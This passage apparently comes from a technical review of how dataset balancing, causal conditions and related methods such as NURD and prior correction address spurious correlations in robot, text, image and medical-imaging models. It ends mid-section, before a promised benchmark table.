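All these patterns treat every factor alike. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) first measured which parts of an instruction robot models tend to neglect. They fine-tuned each model on data in which two factors always went together. For example, every blue object was a star and every cup was red. Then they asked for an object that wasn't there, such as "grasp the blue cup" in a scene with only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star meant the robot had followed colour rather than object type, and reaching for the red cup meant the reverse.

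In this test of colour against object, the model π0.5 followed the colour in about 79% of the attempts where it followed either. Colour had the most influence in all six models, though it tied with object type in one. Object type usually came second and position third, while verbs and sizes tended to have the least influence.

Their collection strategy, called V, devotes more of the budget to the neglected factors. It samples a stair of cells along the grid's diagonal, then adds cells that pair one value of the neglected factor with every value of the dominant one. In a grid of verbs and colours, for example, the robot might practise lifting objects of every colour, so that "lift" is not associated with any single colour.

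On a real arm, each task had 16 possible instructions, and the researchers ran 48 attempts for each condition. They allowed each strategy the same number of demonstrations and the same number of changes to the scene. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Task | Factors | Demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting buns into steamers | Colour and position | 100 | 22.9 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
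| Putting buns into steamers | Colour and position | 200 | 37.5 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| Adding sauce to a pizza | Position and object | 100 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Handling cups | Verb and colour | 100 | 37.5 | 47.9 | 66.7 |

On the bun task, V did better with 100 demonstrations than the other two strategies did with 200. With 100 demonstrations it also did better than a training set covering all 16 instructions, presumably because each instruction in the full set had so few examples. In simulation, V did as well or better in most comparisons. The main exception was a test with verbs and sizes, where one model reached 51% with V and 68% with random combinations.

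The L did worse than random combinations here, although it had usually done better in Gao and colleagues' two-factor simulations, possibly because the factors now came from the instruction. In an L of colours and positions, every colour but one always goes with the same position, so the robot can often ignore the position words without making a mistake.

Qi and colleagues did not test the stair on its own, so their results support V as a whole but don't show how much the extra cells for neglected factors contribute. The success rates also combine instructions from the training set with new ones, so they don't measure recombination alone.

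### Balancing single words in text

Robotics researchers can list the factors in a kitchen. In text, every word might be a nuisance factor, and so might every phrase. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for data that test language understanding, under which no single word should give any information about the label. For every word xᵢ and label y,

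p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive. Gardner and colleagues argue that a model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write, while a competent reader also notices negation and sarcasm. By their standard, "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

They model the way people create unbalanced data as a process of rejection. Suppose someone starts from balanced examples but discards a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The share of the remaining "amazing" examples that are positive is then

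1 / (2 − r)

This is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data set, so collecting more examples the same way does not reduce the imbalance.

A dependence between a word and the label is easier to detect with more examples. If a word appears in 100 texts and 55 of them are positive, chance could easily explain the difference from one half. If it appears in 10,000 texts and 5,500 are positive, the difference is ten standard errors. Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many words failed the test, including common ones such as "for" and "to".

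They also tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words with no other text. Its average confidence in a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. A lone word is an unnatural input, but the test suggests that the model had learned many small imbalances in its training data.

Editing existing texts can restore the balance if the edits change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues proved this under strong assumptions, which they say human editors cannot fully meet, and then compared two sets of real edits. In a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits in which a typical word appeared changed the answer, and almost all of the imbalances disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the imbalances looked much the same as before. An editor who changes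 an "amazing" film to a "dreadful" one changes the word along with the label, so both words keep their old associations.

### Why word combinations remain predictive

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words leaves combinations of words untouched. They give a training set of four texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
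| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard for single words. But a model can still get every example right by memorising the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will mislabel "not very good".

These four texts form a small orthogonal array whose three factors are the first word, the second word and the sentiment. The model is supposed to learn the link between the two words and the sentiment, because that link is the meaning of the phrase. Mutual information does not distinguish it from the link between two contexts and the animal in the photographs, which was an accident of the design.

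A developer could balance the pairs too, by labelling "very good" negative as often as positive, but then the set would contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. They leave open whether an intermediate degree of balance could remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning, but doubt it would be desirable because it could also remove useful knowledge. Even balancing only the pairs would take an enormous amount of work, since a vocabulary of 28,000 words contains about 392 million of them.

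### Deciding which correlations to remove

If statistics alone can't separate shortcuts from meaning, a developer needs to know what the label depends on. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with short restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Each review has a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The sentiment depends on the verb phrase and the adjective, but not on the food.

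Suppose that pizza and sushi reviews are equally common, but 90% of pizza reviews are positive and 90% of sushi reviews are negative, the same proportions as in the skewed cow and camel table. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change a review's sentiment. A developer can remove this link by making half of the reviews of each food positive.

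The adjective is much harder to balance. Suppose 10% of both positive and negative reviews contain a negation. The verb phrase is then uninformative, but 90% of positive reviews contain a favourable adjective and only 10% of negative ones do. To make both uninformative, half of positive reviews would have to read like "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and half of negative ones like "the pizza wasn't delicious". Longer and more varied sentences add more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that text in which no word is informative must be extremely rare.

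Predicting the label and affecting it are therefore separate properties of a word:

| Part of the review | Predicts the sentiment | Changing it can change the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Food, when reviewers prefer pizza | Yes | No |
| Adjective, when negation is rare | Yes | Yes |
| "Was" or "wasn't", when negation is equally common in both classes | No | Yes |

Eisenstein recommends focusing on correlations like the one in the first row, where a word predicts the label but does not affect it. These correlations are unlikely to hold in other data, because another group of reviewers may prefer sushi, while "delicious" will probably keep its meaning. Focusing on them makes balancing manageable, but only if someone understands the task well enough to say which words should not matter. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that do affect the label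 are more common in language tasks. If so, balancing every word would mostly act on words that a model needs.

### Training on many misleading patterns

Another approach is to train a model on many different misleading patterns and hope that it learns to resist others. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy.

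To check each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 patterns, each with one original image and ten generated ones that contain the feature.

Without any special training, the best of 15 models answered 35.0% of the original questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. This is partly because the questions were selected for having misled GPT-4o. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not describe the strongest current models.

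Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the smaller models on about 80% of the patterns and tested them on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent on original questions from the unseen patterns, and on ordinary questions from the same sources:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
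| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The rise from 35.2% to 78.4% was measured on only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only on patterns absent from its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions brought little or no improvement, so practice with the question format does not explain the gain. But the fine-tuning that produced the gain also lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but sacrificed some of the gain.

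The models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. Every generated image in the fine-tuning set contained a feature that pointed to a wrong answer, so the obvious choice was usually a mistake. A model that learned to avoid it would improve on new misleading questions and get worse on ordinary ones, as these models did. This explanation is simpler than the one Yang and colleagues suggest, which is that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene.

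A written warning had a smaller effect but disrupted performance on ordinary questions less. The researchers told models that an image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by only about 2 points.

A jointly balanced fine-tuning set would instead make the answer suggested by each shortcut feature right as often as it is wrong. For the umbrella question, half of the pictures with umbrellas would show rain and half would show sunshine. A model could then not do well by assuming that an umbrella means rain, or that it means sunshine, and would have to use the appearance of the sky.

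## When a balanced sample still gives a biased model

A developer can balance label and context exactly and still get a model that depends on the context. In the earlier example of balanced photographs with dark patches, the only visible feature mixed the animal with the ground. In the product reviews from two websites, balancing created a link between text and site that the original data did not have. Schrouff and colleagues treat both as cases of a more general problem. They use causal graphs to state when balancing works, because that depends on what causes what.

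### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For photos of cows and camels, one arrow runs from the animal to its shape in the picture and another from the ground to the background pixels. Animal and ground are correlated although neither causes the other, so the graph also needs a hidden common cause, such as the region where the photo was taken, with an arrow to each. If the common cause is the only connection between them, the correlation is *purely spurious*.

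It also matters whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. An animal's species causes its shape, so recognising animals is an *anti-causal* task, in which the model predicts a cause from its effect. Whether readers mark a review as helpful depends on its text, so predicting the mark is a *causal* task.

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The object's features, written X* earlier, are causally connected to the label but not to the nuisance factor. Context features are connected only to the nuisance factor, and entangled features are connected to both.

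### The conditions for success

The aim is a model whose expected loss stays the same however contexts are distributed within each class, provided that the share of each class and the photographs within each cell do not change. Schrouff and colleagues call this *risk-invariance*. They prove that the best predictor on the balanced distribution Q has this property under two conditions:

1. **X\* ⊥ Z given Y.** Within each class, the object looks the same in every context. Cows on sand have the same range of shapes as cows on grass.
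2. **E[Y | X] = E[Y | X\*] under Q.** Once someone has the object's features, the rest of the picture does not improve the prediction. Statisticians call X* a *sufficient statistic* for the label.

The best predictor then uses only the object's features, and moving cows from grass to sand does not change how those features are distributed among cows.

The model is also optimal in the worst case. No other model does better on Q, which is one of the possible mixes of contexts, so no other model can have a lower worst-case loss. The published proposition that the model is optimal for every mix is too strong. In the skewed table of 100 photographs, a rule based on shape that is right 80% of the time meets both conditions, but the grass rule is right 90% of the time.

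A developer with a causal graph can check a version of these conditions on the original data. The first condition stays the same. The second now requires that, among photographs with the same recorded context, the context features and entangled features carry no information about the label or the object's features. This fails if cows on grass stand in lush pasture and camels on grass stand in dry scrub, because both settings are recorded as "grass" even though the vegetation identifies the animal. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work even when they fail.

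Even when the data meet the conditions, a trained network can still be biased if it does not come close to the ideal predictor. Its last layers must be able to separate object from context in the features from earlier layers, and balancing cannot ensure this. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that this is why last-layer retraining succeeded only with networks pretrained on large data sets.

Three of the four cases tested use handwritten digits, which a network has to sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The nuisance factor in these is coloured noise across the top of each image. The fourth case uses product reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns are for test data in which the nuisance factors are unrelated to the label.

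| Case | Training data | Data like the training set | Test average | Test, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely spurious link | Skewed | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Purely spurious link | Balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Features cause the label | Classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Features cause the label | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Second, unbalanced factor | Balanced on colour | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
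| Entangled features | Balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

### A purely spurious link

In the first case, 95% of low digits had red noise and 90% of high digits had blue noise. A rule based only on colour would be right on 92.5% of these images, and the network trained on them scored only slightly higher. After training on a balanced set, the network was about equally accurate on the training mix and the test mix, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.0% to 83.6%. Both training sets had 30,000 images, so the improvement was not due to a difference in size.

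The researchers also used a simple classifier to identify the colour from the network's last internal layer. It was correct 99.6% of the time after skewed training but only 48.6% of the time after balanced training, which is no better than guessing, so the network trained on balanced data apparently did not represent the colour at all.

### When the features cause the label

In the second case, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether readers had found a clothing review helpful. They added one of two endings to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The endings were the nuisance factor, and a hidden variable linked them to the helpfulness label.

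Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 65.8% to 57.4%. Part of this drop comes from losing the shortcut, since the jointly balanced model did slightly better on reviews without that shortcut. In theory, balancing should also lower accuracy because it changes the relation between the text and the nuisance factor.

In the two-website example, text and site both affect whether readers mark a review as helpful, so the mark is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram. Text and site start out independent, but they become dependent among reviews with the same mark. A helpful review from the strict site is more likely to be detailed than one from the other site, because brief reviews rarely earn the mark there.

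In the original data, these dependences cancel when the two kinds of review are put back together:

P(X* | Z) = Σ_y P(X* | y, Z) · P(y | Z) = P(X*)

Balancing replaces P(y | Z) with P(y), which upsets the cancellation:

Q(X* | Z) = Σ_y P(X* | y, Z) · P(y)

On the generous site readers mark 70% of reviews as helpful, and on the strict site 30%. Balancing changes both figures to 50%. The shares of detailed reviews are then:

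| Site | Among helpful reviews | Among unhelpful reviews | All reviews, original data | All reviews, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 64% | 17% | 50% | 40% |
| Strict | 83% | 36% | 50% | 60% |

Balancing therefore differs from deleting the unwanted arrow from the graph. If the hidden link between site and mark disappeared, detailed reviews would still make up half of each site's total.

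A *dependence penalty* avoids this problem by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the model when its outputs vary with the nuisance factor. Schrouff and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions of outputs. For causal tasks, they followed Victor Veitch and colleagues' recommendation to penalise any overall difference, so that f(X) ⊥ Z. On the original reviews, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy almost constant however closely the word endings were linked to the label.

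When this penalty was combined with balancing, medium penalties made accuracy depend more on the mix of reviews, and accuracy was generally lower than with the same penalty strength and no balancing. The website example shows why. After balancing, the share of detailed reviews differs between the sites, so a model that interprets the text correctly has to give the sites different average scores. The penalty then pushes the model to ignore some of the information in the text.

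For animal classification and other anti-causal tasks, the suitable penalty compares outputs within each class, to make f(X) independent of Z given Y. The overall penalty can overcorrect on skewed data, as it did in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray experiment. Adding the within-class penalty to the balanced digits changed little, because the network's output already didn't depend on colour.

On balanced data, the within-class penalty gives stronger guarantees than the overall one. If outputs are independent of context within each class, and the classes are equally common in every context, outputs are also independent of context overall. The reverse does not hold, as Schrouff and colleagues show with three coins, A, B and C. The model's feature is whether A and B match, the label is whether A and C match, and the context is whether B and C match. Any two of these are independent, so the data are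 balanced and the overall penalty is zero. But any two also determine the third, so the feature and context together reveal the label.

### A second factor that nobody balanced

In the third case, each image also had a green cross at the top. It appeared on one side for 80% of low digits and on the other side for 90% of high digits. The researchers balanced only the colour. In the test images, the cross was unrelated to the digit, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7%. Accuracy in the worst cell was 55.5%.

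Balancing colour reduced the size of the correlation between colour and cross from 0.60 to 0.16, but the cross still helped to predict the label. This also violates the sufficiency condition, because part of the picture outside the digit remains informative.

Here the within-class penalty did harm. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy levelled off on the training mix but stayed low on the test mix, and accuracy in the worst cell fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues think the network ended up relying entirely on the cross. If the second factor is known, the remedy is to balance it too, as in the designs of the previous section.

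### Entangled features and the NURD method

In the fourth case, the label and the nuisance factor together determined the colour of the noise, by the same OR rule as in the dark-patch example. Red noise appeared only with low digits, while blue noise appeared with both low and high digits. The network could therefore classify every image with red noise as "low" without making an error in training.

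In the test images, the noise colour depended only on the nuisance factor, so half of the high digits had red noise. The network misclassified essentially all of these, which explains the 0.0% accuracy in the worst cell. This test was harsher than one that changes only the mix of contexts, because it also changed how the label and nuisance factor combine to form the image. The original OR rule would never produce high digits with red noise.

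In this case, a medium-strength within-class penalty markedly raised worst-group accuracy and brought accuracy on the training and test mixes close together. The network could use the digit's shape instead of the colour, whereas the feature in the dark-patch example was the only information available.

NURD, the method that Puli and colleagues designed for entangled features, also combines balancing with a penalty. The name stands for nuisance-randomised distillation, and the main version has two steps:

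1. **Balance the data.** Each example gets the weight p(y) / p(y | z) described earlier. The model that estimates an example's weight trains on other examples, because a model that had memorised the label would give a misleading probability.
2. **Learn features that stay independent of the nuisance factor.** A network learns features r(x) that predict the label on the weighted data, with a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the nuisance factor z and the pair [y, r(x)].

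The penalty covers the label and features together because a mixed feature can be independent of the nuisance factor on its own but depend on it once the label is known. A second network, the critic, estimates the mutual information by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, features and nuisance factor from ones where the nuisance factor does not belong to the example.

Puli and colleagues tested NURD after reversing the training correlation. For photographs, they used the border of the picture as the nuisance factor, which saved them from outlining every background by hand. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

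| Task | Standard training | NURD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, y − z and y + z plus noise | 39 | 58 | 62, best linear summary of this kind |
| Coloured digits | 10 | 75 | 75, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds, in a new split | 66 | 83 | 90, trained on balanced data |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37 | 61 | – |

These comparisons do not separate the effects of the penalty and the weights. Only the first task was designed to have entangled features. The gain on X-rays is large, but Puli and colleagues consider 61% far too low for use in a clinic. Another version of NURD, which balances the data by generating images, reached only 41% on the X-rays, and its classifiers did no better than chance on the birds.

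### Finding out which condition failed

Real data do not come with a causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues looked for ways to infer the problem from a model's behaviour. They used the blond-hair task from CelebA and tested every network on balanced data:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
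| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after pretraining on ImageNet | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with within-class penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

The last column shows how differently the network scores men and women with the same hair label, where 0 means no difference. Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy and halved this difference, but worst-group accuracy was still 16 points below the average.

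The diagnosis assumes that hair colour causes the pixels, as in other anti-causal tasks, and then tries each possible cause:

- **Poor internal features.** If these were the problem, pretraining should make the network's treatment of men and women more equal. It raised accuracy but hardly changed the difference between them.
- **Entangled features.** As the within-class penalty gets stronger, performance should level off once the network relies on the object's own features.
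- **Another factor.** The same penalty should make worst-group accuracy fall sharply, as it did with the green cross.

Worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%, so Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another factor, which they could not identify, was probably responsible. None of the other attributes recorded in CelebA showed a major new correlation with blond hair after balancing, although many small correlations might add up. Their conclusion is tentative because worst-group accuracy under the penalty varied by about 17 points between runs. The network also scored men and women almost identically, so it must have done about equally badly on one hair label for both.

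### Why training data cannot identify the nuisance factor

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues prove that if the other factor is unknown, no algorithm can in general find it from the training inputs and labels alone.

Suppose that a picture has only two features, shape and ground. In the training set each matches the label 90% of the time, and within each class they are independent. The data could come from either of two worlds:

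| | Shape matches the label | Ground matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both worlds | 90% | 90% |
| Later data, first world | 90% | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Later data, second world | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 90% |

With two yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible prediction rules. Puli and colleagues check them all and find that only the rule that follows the shape beats guessing throughout the first world. In the second world, that rule can be wrong every time. The training data are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm that chooses the right rule for one must fail in the other. More examples would not help, because they would come from the same distribution.

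People usually avoid this problem because they know that shape, not grass, defines a cow. The theorem means that an algorithm needs this knowledge in some form, such as context labels, data sets with different correlations, or an assumption about training. For instance, methods that treat an ordinary network's mistakes as examples of rare contexts assume that the network has relied on the nuisance factor.

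Puli and colleagues propose using knowledge about the object instead. They destroy its features, for example by cutting a picture into patches and shuffling them, which removes the animal's shape but keeps much of the ground's colour and texture. A model that can still predict the label from the damaged picture must be using something other than shape, and its predictions can supply the weights for balancing. These weights give exactly the nuisance-randomised distribution if the damage removes all information about the object beyond what the nuisance factor carries, and keeps everything in the nuisance factor that helps to predict the label.

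This worked better than standard training on Waterbirds, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences. NURD performed about as well with weights from damaged inputs as it did with a recorded nuisance factor. A developer still has to decide what to destroy in the inputs. If the shuffled patches are large enough to show the animal's head, the weights will also discourage the model from using the head.

### Unrecorded factors in pictures of people

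Researchers had seen the effects of unbalanced factors before this theory existed. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and activities in imSitu, another collection. The researchers removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

To measure the remaining bias, they trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the network's outputs. A second classifier guessed gender from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the network's overall accuracy. *Bias amplification* is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's.

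| Training data | Gender guessed from network outputs | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but amplification stayed nearly the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabeled features are responsible. Suppose men and women appear equally often in cooking scenes, and these scenes often include children. A network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the network will label too many women as cooking. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so it was not possible to balance everything else in the pictures.

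The measure may overstate the problem somewhat, because the gender classifier received the network's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels. The scores can contain information about gender that never changes the network's final answer.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained a critic to predict gender from the network's internal features, and trained the network to recognise objects while making that prediction fail. On the original data, this cut amplification to 4.6 points for COCO and 6.6 for imSitu, and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Balancing the data as well cut amplification to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but the F1 score on COCO fell from 53.8 to 39.0, mostly because balancing had discarded nearly three quarters of the pictures.

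In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on a much larger scale, training more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from the web. One version of the data removed the correlation between gender and occupation. Another also removed correlations between gender and 42 *proxies*, such as briefcases, helmets and tools. They used a language model to list these possible links between gender and occupation.

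Proxies matter even when gender and occupation are independent. If photographs of male pilots show a cockpit more often than photographs of female pilots do, a model that reasonably uses cockpits to recognise pilots will recognise male pilots more easily. The features that identify the occupation differ between men and women within the same occupation, so the data do not meet the first condition for success.

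Balancing gender and occupation reduced the models' tendency to associate occupations with one gender, but balancing the proxies as well strengthened it again. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra requirements conflicted with the original one, because no selection of examples could satisfy them all. Their causal analysis also shows that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can increase dependence. Balancing the proxies did reduce the models' tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no evidence of either.

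The timing of balancing also mattered for occupations. Training on balanced data for the last 10% of the run corrected most of the general preference for one gender. It did much less to weaken links between gender and occupation, which faded gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, on ten billion filtered examples, with and without balancing that included the proxies. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation, such as nurse. For the occupation with the largest gender gap, balancing reduced the difference in how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied scenes. Image recognition also improved slightly. Because substantial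 gender gaps remained, they recommend combining balancing with other methods.

### Unrecorded factors in hospital data

Pooling medical images from several hospitals can create a shortcut, just as pooling the two photographers' collections of cows and camels can. In a comparison of four public chest X-ray collections, pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of images in one and 1.3% in another.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images from one hospital, then on images from that hospital plus a second. They tested both versions on data from the two hospitals together and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. They made 108 comparisons, covering nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them, or 43%,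 even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the total number of images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

The pattern of errors suggested that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the combinations that a hospital-based rule would get right and fell for those it would get wrong. The networks could identify the hospitals. A simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly using the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, including hospitals whose images the network had never seen. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right 73% of the time from an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image, compared with 25% for guessing among four hospitals.

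To balance the data, Compton and colleagues removed images, mostly healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. The results depended on whether adding the second hospital had helped in the first place:

| Effect of adding the second hospital | Comparisons | Effect of then balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered worst-group accuracy | 47 | Better than unbalanced pooling in 45, and in 33 of these also better than one hospital alone |
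| Raised worst-group accuracy | 61 | Worse than unbalanced pooling in 26 |

Balancing therefore usually reduced the harm, but in about a quarter of the 45 improved cases, training on one hospital would still have been at least as good. Discarding images caused part of this shortfall. When every training set had the same number of images, balanced pooling did worse than a single hospital in 16% of comparisons, versus 27% when sizes varied.

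Compton and colleagues also suggest that entangled features may explain some failures. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the networks trained to detect it had the features that identified the hospital least clearly. This agrees with the theory that balancing can fail when the image does not fully reveal the nuisance factor, but the evidence is indirect. Their method also left the disease rare in both hospitals, so the classes remained unequal. Worst-group accuracy was often very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia.

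Balancing disease between hospitals may still leave it linked to a scanner, because departments in one hospital may use different scanners and see different patients. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) showed how strong such a link can be within one institution. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients to train networks to distinguish image slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner of one magnetic field strength, and every slice without one came from a scanner of another.

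Two types of network reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same link. On an ordinary mix of patients they scored 52% and 55%, close to guessing, while networks trained on random samples scored 77–82%. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. Linking the label to ethnicity or menopausal status in the same way lowered test accuracy less, to around 70%.

This design was extreme because every slice with a tumour came from one type of scanner. But Won and colleagues could not see any difference between example images from the two types. The hospital had recorded the field strength of each scan, so a developer could balance it. Without that record, inspecting the images would not have revealed the shortcut.

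## When context carries useful information

The strength of a scanner's magnet has no bearing on whether a patient has a tumour, but some contexts are evidence about the label. If 95% of the animals on a stretch of desert are camels, a traveller who sees a vague shape there should expect a camel. A model trained on a jointly balanced sample does not learn this link between sand and camels, because cows were as common on sand as camels in its training data. Developers introduce this bias on purpose to reduce errors where context is misleading, but it also reduces accuracy where context is informative.

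Suppose that a blurred animal on sand looks twice as likely to be a cow as a camel. With equal numbers of both on sand, the right probability of a cow is 2/3, or 67%. To adapt this answer to the desert, multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

| | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model's probability | 67% | 33% |
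| Share of animals on sand in training | 50% | 50% |
| Share of animals on sand in use | 5% | 95% |
| Ratio of use to training | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Probability × ratio | 0.067 | 0.633 |
| Rescaled probability | 9.5% | 90.5% |

For a photograph x with context c, the correction is

P_use(y | x, c) ∝ P_train(y | x, c) · P_use(y | c) / P_train(y | c)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, give a version for cases where the model is also unsure of the context. It applies the same ratio to every pair of label and context, then adds up the results for each label. They compare it to interpreting a medical test, where a positive result may still leave the disease unlikely if it is rare among patients like this one.

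### What the correction assumes

The formula works only if each object-context pairing looks the same in use as in training. If the camels at a new site carry packs that hide their humps, a shape that used to be evidence for a cow may now be evidence for a camel, but the formula still uses the old odds.

The new frequencies must also be roughly right. In this example, the model predicts "camel" whenever camels make up more than two thirds of the animals on sand. An estimate of 80% instead of 95% would therefore lower its confidence from 90% to 67% without changing its prediction. An estimate on the wrong side of that threshold does more harm because it changes the prediction. On a beach where 95% of the animals are cows, the correct probability of a cow is 97%. A model corrected for the desert would give less than 10% and predict "camel", whereas the uncorrected model would predict "cow".

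Finally, the model's probabilities must be *calibrated*, meaning that predictions given a probability of 67% are right about 67% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the network gave the blurred animal a 99% chance of being a cow, the correction would reduce this only to 84%, and the answer would still be wrong.

Even a perfect correction makes some cells worse. Suppose that the animal's shape gives the right answer 99% of the time in clear photographs, which make up four fifths of the total, and two thirds of the time in blurred ones. In use, 95% of animals on sand are camels and 95% of those on grass are cows. The accuracies are then:

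| | Clear photographs | Blurred photographs | All photographs | Rare pairings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 99% | 67% | 93% | 93% |
| Corrected model | 99% | 95% | 98% | 79% |

In clear photographs, the two models agree because the animal's shape outweighs the ground. In blurred ones, the corrected model relies on the ground, so it is usually right but misidentifies every blurred cow on sand. The correction therefore suits a developer who cares most about average accuracy, but not one who cares most about the object-context combination with the lowest accuracy.

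### Estimating the new frequencies

A developer may have photographs from the new site but no labels for them. Sun and colleagues estimate the frequencies by starting from the training frequencies and repeating two steps. They correct the network's probabilities for each photograph using the current estimate, then average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.

The network itself learns from an objective that treats all cells as equally common, so that it doesn't rely on the shortcut instead of the object. Balancing and correcting are compatible because balancing helps the network learn what objects look like, while the correction adds information about how common they are.

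Sun and colleagues tested this on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the context was the patient's sex. They trained on strongly correlated data and tested on 21 mixes of label and context, from perfect correlation to its reverse. Standard networks got steadily worse as the mix moved away from the training data, while networks trained to ignore the context scored about the same throughout. The adapted networks matched the networks trained to ignore context when label and context were independent, and did better than them on the other mixes.

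On four familiar benchmarks, the average accuracies in per cent were:

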